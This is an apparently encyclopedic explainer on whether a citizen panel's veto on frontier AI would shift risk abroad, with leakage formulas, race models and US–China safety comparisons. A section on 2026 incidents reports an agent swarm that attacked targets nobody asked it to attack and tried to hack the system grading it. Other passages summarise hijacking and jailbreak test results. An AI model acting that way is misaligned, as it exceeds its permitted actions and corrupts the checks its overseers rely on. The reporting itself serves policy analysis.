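# Risk leakage when one country's citizen panel restrains frontier AI development

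## National citizen panels, frontier AI and the meaning of risk leakage

Risk leakage is the rise in AI risk abroad that a country causes by restraining its own AI developers. It resembles carbon leakage, where emissions grow in other countries because one country taxes or caps its own. Some campaigners and scholars want panels of ordinary citizens, drawn by lottery, to hold binding power over the most advanced AI work. If only one country stopped this work, developers elsewhere could take it up, and that country could still face the consequences.

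There are four main views of such a national veto. Some people expect it to move the danger abroad, while others expect a halt in a leading country to slow development everywhere. A third group would make the restraint depend on what rival countries do, and a fourth thinks a democratic veto is worth having regardless. Much of the dispute is about how much activity would move, whether rivals could do the stopped work, and whether restraint in one country would spread to others.

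### Frontier AI and how it crosses borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told US senators that the companies doing this work are trying to build AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, and after that AI far more capable than any human (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The companies' own safety documents describe severe risks along the way: AI that helps amateurs carry out bioterror attacks, AI that assists sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control. A veto would target dangers of this kind.

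Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which covers specialised chips, the software that runs on them and the data centres that house them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Some developers publish this file for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and nobody can recall them after release.

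Some abilities can also pass from a stronger model to a weaker one through distillation, which means training the weaker model on the stronger one's outputs. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, though Toner stresses that it cannot reproduce a whole model. Open weights and distillation both matter for a national veto because either can let developers in one country benefit from another country's work without any chips or engineers crossing the border.

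### How a citizen panel works and what it is good at

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, picked by lottery (sortition) to reflect the population, who hear evidence, deliberate, and then decide or advise. The largest panels are usually called citizens' assemblies and have about 50 to 150 members, according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*. Organisers send invitations at random, then pick a smaller group from those who accept, matching the population on age, gender, ethnicity and social background. Members question experts and advocates, discuss the issue in small groups with independent facilitators, and agree on conclusions. Across 89 assemblies in an OECD database, the average assembly had 85 members, met on nine days over 17 weeks, and cost about £758,000, though not every organiser reported costs.

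Frontier AI can change a lot in seventeen weeks, which is one reason to choose carefully what a panel decides. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four jobs: saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Panels suit the first and the last. Diagnosis needs quick work by specialists, and briefing a whole assembly on a dangerous flaw could spread knowledge of it. For emergencies, Xiyue proposes that a panel set limits in advance so that officials can act fast within them.

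*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering argument. It proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems that requires a number δ, the failure rate society accepts in a given use. Testing can measure how often a system fails but not what failure rate is acceptable, so someone has to choose δ before the test results can be judged. It recommends choosing δ through public deliberation rather than leaving the choice to the developer.

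It therefore makes sense for a panel to set the acceptable level of risk and for a specialist regulator to measure whether a planned model exceeds it. This is hard to do for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to write acceptance criteria that connect meaningfully to actual harms. The effect of a national veto also depends on what developers in other countries do next, which deliberation about values cannot settle. A panel would have to rely on experts to estimate this, as a jury relies on them for forensic evidence, and then decide how much uncertainty to accept.

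### What campaigners and scholars have proposed

The clearest demand for binding power came from a British protest coalition. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of leading AI companies. The organisers wanted the UK government to "back binding Citizens’ Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions", according to *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), by the regulatory news service MLex.

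The coalition's members had different aims, according to a press release by PauseAI (2026). PauseAI UK wants a global pause on frontier research until developers know how to build powerful AI safely. Pull the Plug focuses on the harms and democratic oversight of current AI products, while Assemble promotes citizens' assemblies in general. On that account, none of the three was asking for a British panel to halt British frontier work while everyone else carried on. That outcome would require Parliament to make an assembly's decisions binding and the assembly to vote to stop. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* cast doubt on whether assemblies would gain much influence over AI, because climate and economic movements had rarely made headway with the same demand.

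Public pressure for the idea has been weak so far. A petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, would have obliged the government to enact everything a national assembly recommended. It closed on 24 September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, with 85 signatures; a government response requires 10,000. American polling looks more favourable, although it asked about much less than a veto. 66% of Americans support citizen panels that help set AI rules, according to Blue Rose Research figures cited in One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*.

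The law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a more detailed scheme for the United States in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 people, drawn by lottery, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that state the values a developer trains its model to follow. Candidates could come from AI companies, research groups, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train a model on one of the three to win federal contracts that carried this condition, but it could turn those contracts down. The council would have commercial leverage over how models behave but no power to stop anyone from building them.

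Some of the more ambitious plans skip the national level. One Project would give lottery-chosen assemblies authority to set binding goals and red lines. It would place them under a Global AI Assembly because it argues that no single country's rules can govern companies that operate everywhere. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, also look to an assembly that represents humanity rather than one nation.

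### No country has created a binding veto

So far as public records show, no country has given a citizen panel a binding veto over frontier AI. The panels that have dealt with AI gave advice, mostly on its use. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly selected citizens produced 20 proposals, which the organisers offer as guidance for policymakers (EPFL AI Center, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents approved 35 recommendations on how their local government should use AI (New America, *Assembling in the Age of AI*). In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has called twice for a national assembly on AI, most recently in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That assembly would also have an advisory task, considering how the country should respond to AI.

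Panels on other subjects rarely have more power. In *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025) compared eight European panels or panel systems that were formally institutionalised to some degree and found that most are strictly consultative. The one most firmly established in law is in Belgium's German-speaking community. Even there, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) explained when the system was new, parliament must debate a panel's recommendations at least twice, and parliament, the government and the responsible minister must reply, but the law does not require them to agree.

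The president of the Polish city of Gdańsk said that the city would treat the recommendations of its 2016 and 2017 citizens' assemblies as binding, and the city carried out about 75% of them. But Gąsiorowska (2023), in *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens’ Assemblies*, found that at least 11% of the recommendations were carried out for other reasons, such as national law or pressure from interest groups, and that officials had planned or even started some measures before the assemblies met. Neither side took an interest in monitoring what happened afterwards. If a promise to follow recommendations had such limited effect on city policy, a citizen panel's veto over some of the world's most valuable companies would presumably need a statute and a body with the power to check compliance.

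### Stopping training and stopping deployment

A legislature writing such a statute would have to decide which stage of AI development it covers. A veto on training prevents a model from being created. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how ordinary regulators could gradually gain that power. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually regulators could approve or refuse each run, as they already do with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A citizen panel could make the final decision in such a system, or set the standard that the regulator applies.

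A veto on deployment lets a company train a model but not put it into use. One advantage is that panel members could look at test results from a finished model instead of forecasts about an unbuilt one. But this veto covers less than a veto on training. Toner points out that frontier companies increasingly automate their own work with their own models, some of them unreleased, and that many researchers fear a runaway loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If the law defined deployment as release to the public, that loop could continue inside a company without triggering the veto. The veto also leaves a trained model that could be stolen. A leading model's weights fill a file of perhaps several terabytes, and anyone who copies the file gets the model's abilities without needing the research team or paying for the training.

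The stage at which the panel can veto a model also affects what can leak. If the panel vetoes training, the risk is that developers train new models elsewhere. If it vetoes deployment, the finished model already exists, and its owner has a strong incentive to launch it from another country unless the law forbids that too. If the owner published the weights anywhere, the veto would have almost no effect, even at home.

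### Relocation, replacement and the leakage rate

Leakage can happen through relocation, where the restrained developer moves its work to another country, or through replacement, where a different developer abroad does the work or takes the lead. The difference affects how dangerous the leaked work is. A company that relocates keeps its staff, methods and safety habits but leaves its old regulator behind. A replacement could be more careful than the original developer or much less careful.

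The leakage rate, L, is the extra frontier activity abroad that the restraint causes, divided by the activity that it stops at home. Economists calculate carbon leakage rates in the same way. A foreign data centre that would have been built anyway does not count towards L, so estimating L requires a comparison with what would have happened without the veto. L can exceed 100% if the restraint causes more activity abroad than it stops at home. It can also be negative if the restraint reduces activity abroad, perhaps because other governments follow the example or because foreign developers relied on the work that stopped.

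Suppose that a veto stops q units of frontier work, where a unit might be a fixed amount of training compute. Each unit carries risk h at home and risk f abroad. The veto removes risk of qh at home. It causes Lq units of new work abroad, which add risk of qLf. The net change in risk is then

qLf − qh = q(Lf − h).

Setting this to zero gives the break-even leakage rate, L = h/f, at which the added risk abroad cancels the risk removed at home. The veto reduces total risk below that rate and increases it above that rate. The break-even rate does not depend on the quantity q, so a bigger home industry makes the gain or loss larger but does not change whether the veto reduces total risk.

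Suppose, for illustration, that q = 100, h = 1 and f = 2, so a unit of work is twice as risky abroad as at home. The break-even rate is then 1/2, or 50%.

| Leakage rate | Change in work abroad | Change in risk abroad | Change in risk at home | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +15 units | +30 | −100 | −70 |
| 80% | +80 units | +160 | −100 | +60 |
| −20% | −20 units | −40 | −100 | −140 |

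Whether a veto reduces risk depends heavily on f, the risk of work abroad relative to the same work at home. If the two are equally risky, the break-even rate is 100%, and a veto does harm only when more work starts abroad than stops at home. If foreign work is four times as risky, the break-even rate falls to 25%. So two people can agree on how much work would move abroad and still disagree about the veto, because only one of them trusts foreign developers.

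Relocation and replacement can also occur together, with different risks. Suppose 30 of the 100 stopped units relocate at a risk of 1 each, and other developers replace 20 more at a risk of 2 each. The veto removes a risk of 100, but relocation and replacement add 30 + 40 = 70, so the net change is −30. If other developers instead replaced all 50 units at a risk of 2 each, the veto would leave total risk unchanged.

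### Where the formula fails

The formula adds up the risks, but the chances of separate catastrophes can't simply be added. If each of 100 units carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, addition would give 100%, but the true chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Halving the number of units would lower it only to about 39%, so stopping part of the work reduces the danger less than proportionally while the rest continues. The risks are also unlikely to be independent. If every developer uses a method with the same hidden flaw, one more developer may add little risk.

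Many developers assess marginal risk, the extra risk a release adds to what existing models already pose. Each developer can then truthfully report a small increase while total risk grows. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, another unsolved problem is how to measure risk so that results are comparable between developers and still reflect the accumulated risk.

Another weakness is that the veto itself could change f. If it made foreign developers more or less careful, the change would affect their existing work as well as the leaked units. The earlier example can be extended to include 200 units of work that were under way abroad before the veto. If foreign developers see a chance to win and take less care, so that f rises from 2 to 2.5, the result at 15% leakage goes from −70 to +37.5. If losing a competitor eases the pressure on them and f falls from 2 to 1.5, the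 result at 80% leakage goes from +60 to −80. In both cases the change in caution outweighs the change in volume. A low leakage rate is therefore little reassurance without some idea of how rivals would behave.

Perhaps most seriously, the formula leaves out timing and which developer finishes first. Suppose a home developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest foreign rival in building a system with dangerous new abilities, and a veto delays it by 18 months. If the rival doesn't change its plans, leakage measured as activity is zero, and the veto counts as an unqualified success under the formula. Yet the rival now finishes six months before the home developer, which is replacement in the sense of taking the lead. The world also gets 12 more months before anyone has such a system, which safety researchers and governments could use. Whether the extra time is worth losing the lead depends on what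 people do with it and how far they trust the rival. If the delay were six months, the home developer would still finish first, so the size of the American lead over China matters a great deal in judging a veto in the United States.

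## The case that a national veto moves the danger abroad

Many people who build or govern frontier AI think that if a country stopped its own developers, developers elsewhere would take up the work with less care or for worse ends, and the country would lose the influence that came with leading. In terms of the break-even formula, they expect both the leakage rate and f, the risk of a unit of work abroad, to be high.

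### The argument from rivals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is one of the fullest statements of this view. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American developer, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a coordinated slowdown instead. He gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not.

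Amodei also thinks that a careful developer in the lead makes the whole industry safer, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that the leader publishes. Anthropic also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He thinks the effect is weaker when the careful company is not in the lead. If he is right, a veto that stopped Anthropic would not only deprive the world of its models but also weaken its influence on safety at other companies.

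The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's testimony about his own company, which profits from leading, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Leading companies can also lower the industry's standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that called for a pause in 2023, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near danger thresholds, and that some of them now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

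American politicians put the argument about rivals more simply. On 15 September 2026, soon after Amodei first called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, with "serious national security implications for every American family" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). In June, Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called this the biggest AI risk for America.

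Neither man opposed every kind of restraint. Johnson wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent refused to have the government shield AI companies from liability. They object to a halt, so their objection would largely not apply to a citizen panel that could only order audits.

In 2023, opponents of a pause predicted how a halt in a few countries might go wrong. Other governments would court AI investment. Some researchers would work remotely for foreign companies or secretly train models on rented foreign hardware, and the first to do so would probably be those who worried least about safety. So relocation could be more dangerous when staff leave one by one than when a whole company moves, because the more careful staff may stay behind. Nobody had tried the policy, however, and the prediction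 assumed that less careful people are more willing to move.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of developers competing to build the first transformative AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

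A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner when µ is 10 but can overcome any difference in skill when µ is 0.5.

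Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

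se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster, 1 − s, rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as skill matters more. Extra teams increase the danger because each team is less likely to win and so loses less by being reckless.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is then its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1.5:

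| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Teams are safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. More rivals usually increase the risk, but when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes a weak, reckless winner less likely. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

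Ignorance of a rival's capabilities may make a team more cautious when it moves only once, but that result may not hold in a race that unfolds over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace, because each needs to see what the other is doing.

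### When a veto binds only one team

Under its own assumptions, the race model mostly supports leaving the race, though it is often taken to support the argument from rivals. If one of two teams stops, the other has nobody to beat and no reason to skimp on safety, so the risk falls to zero. If one of five stops, with µ = 1.5, e = 1 and no information, the risk falls from 70% to 62.5%. These results depend on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that all teams think alike about safety and differ only in skill. The expectation that the remaining team will be careless by nature therefore needs support from outside the model.

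The result changes if capabilities are public and the team that stops is the leader. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 3.0, 1.6 and 1.5, with e = 1. The leader is 1.4 ahead, so it can choose complete safety and still win. If a veto removes it, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead, chooses a safety level of 0.1, and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. This is probably the model's best support for the view that a veto moves the danger abroad.

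Removing the leader can also lower the risk. If three teams have capabilities of 3.0, 2.9 and 1.5, the leader is under heavy pressure from the second team, but without the leader, the second team can be completely safe. In a race of three or more, the gap between first and second place has the same probability distribution as the gap between second and third. Removing the leader therefore leaves the average risk unchanged, and whether it raises or lowers the risk in a particular race depends on how close together the remaining teams are.

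Chinese developers seem close together in capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. CAISI reported that by August another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had overtaken it on a test of writing software exploits, scoring 32% to GLM-5.2's 21% or so. If an American veto left these companies to compete for first place, they would probably take large risks, based on the theoretical model, though one test is weak evidence of how they rank overall.

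A veto can also force a developer to be safe without forcing it out of the race. With two teams again, µ = 1.5, e = 1 and no information, requiring one team to choose complete safety raises the other team's best safety level from 0.75 to about 0.90. The unrestricted team wins 56% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 25% to between 5% and 6%. A panel that lets developers continue below an acceptable level of risk is closer to this case than to a complete halt.

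However, the free team's response depends on the rewards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game between two developers who each commit to being always safe or always unsafe. With the game's payoffs, a developer facing a safe opponent does better by being unsafe unless this carries more than about a 51.5% chance of losing everything. Binding one developer to be safe therefore leaves its rival with an incentive to be unsafe at any risk below that level.

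Enmity may matter more than any of this. A country that leaves a two-team race gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward its rival, because the rival then builds the AI safely. Suppose µ = 0.5, so that cutting corners pays off well, and nobody knows anyone's capability. At e = 0.5, leaving is worth 0.5 and racing only 0.375. At e = 0.9, leaving is worth 0.1 and racing about 0.15, although racing now carries a 72% chance of disaster. A country that dreads its rival's success this much would rather race, even if it expects the rival to be perfectly careful. Evidence about safety practices therefore can't settle the part of the argument from rivals that concerns who would hold the technology.

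### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

The claim about carelessness, however, can be tested. Much of the American debate is about China, and most of the evidence compares developers in the two countries. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale where a C is worth 2.0. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47. None of these three had published a safety framework, which explains how a developer will identify and respond to severe risks.

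Nationality explains only part of this. The American company xAI scored 0.65, below two of the three Chinese companies, and France's Mistral came last with 0.33. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. An American veto that stopped both Anthropic and xAI would stop two companies that take very different levels of care. No company in the index got more than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for preventing loss of control and other extreme outcomes.

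Published frameworks are also weak evidence of careful behaviour. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged twelve of them against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, and the commitments were often so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had complied. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks also differ in how often companies test their models and in whether they commit to deleting a dangerous model's weights or only to pausing its development.

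The absence of a framework may not mean much either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Half came with a safety framework, but only one of the five Chinese agents did. The index notes that Chinese companies may not document their compliance publicly. Five agents are also too few to support strong conclusions about a country.

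Chinese developers must follow government rules on generative AI, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mostly reflected this regulation. They called a strategy of complete deference to government guidance on highly advanced AI "complete passivity." The rules also don't seem to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes adding this requirement, and notes that Chinese companies acknowledge such tests but have not adopted them systematically. It also cites signs of convergence, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of frontier risks, which use some of the same methods as American and British ones.

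Tests of the models themselves show a clearer difference. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable than leading American ones to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. When tested with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests and American models with 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

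A year later, the results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, and it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building a software exploit step by step. These results show that a figure from one Chinese developer can't be applied to the whole country. They don't prove that Chinese safeguards improved, because DeepSeek and Z.ai are different companies and the tests changed.

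CAISI's comparison is also tilted in favour of American models. Part of the centre's mission is to advance American leadership in AI. It tested the American models with their public safeguards on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any extra filters the developers' own services might apply. For open-weight models, this is still a fair test of what a criminal running the model privately could get. It may even understate the danger, since CAISI notes that users can remove the refusals altogether.

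Open release is probably the best reason to think that work in China carries a higher risk of misuse, but American developers can release their models openly too. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the 2025 comparison, is open-weight. Bessent told Congress in September that more open-source American models were needed to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If American developers follow this advice, American work will become riskier, and the gap in misuse risk between the two countries will narrow.

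### The American incidents of 2026

The best-known loss-of-control incident of 2026 involved an American developer. It is called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, after the developer and a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

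Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, says that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at his own company. So the two companies with the world's best safety grades both had agents that misbehaved in this way. Their grades evidently did not mean that they had their most advanced systems under control.

These incidents show that h, the risk of work at home, can't be treated as small, but they don't show that American work is riskier than Chinese work. American developers run the most capable agents, which can do more damage when they go wrong, and Chinese developers may meet the same problems when their models catch up. American companies also publish more about their failures. If Chinese companies have reported fewer incidents, they may have had fewer or may have chosen not to disclose them.

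### What the evidence says about f/h

Estimates of f/h vary widely depending on the measure used. The average index score is 1.78 for the five American companies and 0.74 for the three Chinese ones. If that ratio is used as a proxy for relative risk, foreign work would be 2.4 times as risky and the break-even leakage rate would be about 42%. Based on the jailbreak figures for DeepSeek, foreign work would be 8 to 20 times as risky, with a break-even rate between 5% and 13%. A count of publicly known agent attacks on outside systems might well make American work look riskier.

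None of these ratios measures the chance of a catastrophe. Grade points are not probabilities, and a model that answers ten times as many dangerous questions isn't necessarily ten times as likely to help kill people, especially if it is less capable. The evidence therefore doesn't support a numerical range for f/h, but it does indicate that a unit of work in China is more likely to produce a capable model that anyone can download and misuse. It doesn't show which country's work carries more risk of loss of control, which worries supporters of a veto at least as much as misuse does.

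The ratio would also differ for another country. If a British panel stopped work in London, American companies might be the most likely to take it up, and the comparison between the United States and China would hardly matter. The claim about worse ends is also hard to generalise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. The US government accuses leading Chinese firms of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. Many Americans would still much rather see their own military use these models than China's, but a citizen of a third country might see less difference.

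### Whether the race argument creates the danger

The law scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that when each country drops safeguards for fear that its rivals will, all of them become less safe. He calls the belief behind this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes its three promises: that deregulation secures a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country more secure. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which he takes as evidence against a lasting lead. He also expects a race without safeguards to weaken security, first by giving adversaries better tools for information warfare, then by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and finally by leading countries to deploy AI that nobody can control.

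There is some evidence of this cycle. The American companies that weakened their pause pledges did so partly in response to competitors, who could now cite the weakened pledges in turn. There is also suspicion on both sides. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese telecoms analyst who says that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". An official in Beijing who believed this could use Johnson's argument almost word for word.

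Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the criticism further in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and that an American rush to build it could provoke China to start. The United States might then lose the race, end up in a war, or share in a general loss of control over AI. If they are right, the case against a veto assumes a Chinese race that American racing could partly cause.

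People who expect a veto to move the danger abroad can fairly reply that a threat can be real even if the people who fear it helped to create it, and that one country can't end a race just by leaving. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed while safety researchers try to keep up. When the chance of disaster is moderate, both racing and slowing down are stable outcomes, because each firm does best by matching the other. Under those conditions, Abiri would be right that the countries are stuck in a race they could avoid, and critics of a veto would be right that a country that stopped alone would be worse off.

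They can also point out that Abiri defends regulation rather than a halt. His evidence that clear rules attract investment and that good governance helps companies work faster does not apply to a veto, whose purpose is to stop work. A country could accept his whole argument, regulate its developers strictly, and still refuse to let a citizen panel shut them down.

The dispute over how long a lead lasts is harder to judge. Abiri's figure probably understates the gap, because the best models score near the maximum on many public tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. If leads are this large, stopping gives up more than Abiri suggests. If they do vanish within months, rivals can quickly take up whatever a veto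 stops, as the veto's critics have long argued. But part of that catching up comes from distillation, as Bessent himself complained to Congress, and to the extent that Chinese developers advance by copying American models, racing ahead gives them better models to copy.

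## The case that restraint in the leading country slows everyone

If Chinese developers advance partly by learning from American models, they would have less to learn from once American work stopped. Some supporters of restraint therefore expect little leakage from a halt in the leading country, and think leakage could even be negative, as it is for carbon in some economic models.

### What followers take from the leader

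In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. *America First*, an essay published that August, asks whether the United States needs anyone else's agreement. It points out a tension between two popular claims, that China would overtake America if America slowed down and that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If the second claim is true, slowing American models might slow everyone, with "no treaty required". Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, treats Chinese copying of American models as something to prevent, while *America First* treats it as a reason to think that restraint would work.

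Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, and weaker models and algorithms to steal.

The evidence in *America First* is thin, as its author admits. It consists mostly of "a few interesting tweets", and the essay calls its conclusion speculation. It also notes that American developers now rely on several techniques that Chinese developers invented, so learning goes in both directions. The author would like someone to measure how much each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models.

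tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, break that question into parts. Homegrown capability comes from China's own compute, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return from America, help from American models, and reinforcement learning environments bought from American suppliers, which are practice tasks that score a model's attempts automatically. They argue that today's gap matters less than the gap that would exist if America slowed down.

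An American halt would leave China with some US-derived inputs. Chinese developers could still distil existing American models and use them to write code, though they would get no new ones. Chip smuggling could continue, and might become easier if American companies needed fewer chips. Suppliers of training environments would lose their American customers and might look for Chinese ones, and some researchers who lost their work in California would probably return to China. So even if most Chinese progress were US-derived, a halt might remove only a modest part of it.

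tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation because it may matter a lot and looks fixable. But blocking it and stopping work at home partly substitute for each other. If America blocked distillation first, Chinese progress would slow immediately and the American lead would grow. A later halt would then have less effect on Chinese developers, because they would already have lost what they used to copy. The halt would start from a safer position, but its leakage rate would be closer to zero than to a negative number.

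### How long a stop the lead can cover

Suppose a panel stops the leading country's development for 12 months when it is 7 months ahead of a follower that has been matching its speed. The 7-month lead is illustrative, though *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible Chinese lag of up to nine months. If the follower keeps its full speed, it makes 12 months of progress, measured at the leader's normal pace, and ends 5 months ahead. If it slows to half speed, it makes only 6 months of progress and ends 1 month behind.

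More generally, a leader that is G months ahead and stops for T months ends with a lead of

G − rT,

where r is the follower's speed during the stop as a share of its normal speed. The lead runs out after G/r months, which is 7 months at full speed, 14 at half speed and 28 at quarter speed.

However, a follower may not slow down straight away, because on the first day of the stop it still has 7 months' worth of the leader's work to learn from. It might continue at full speed until it catches up and has nobody left to copy. The last column of the table shows this case. Positive numbers mean that the original leader is still ahead.

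| Length of stop | Follower keeps full speed | Follower falls to half speed at once | Follower falls to half speed on drawing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +4 | +5.5 | +4 |
| 6 months | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| 12 months | −5 | +1 | −2.5 |
| 18 months | −11 | −2 | −5.5 |
| 24 months | −17 | −5 | −8.5 |

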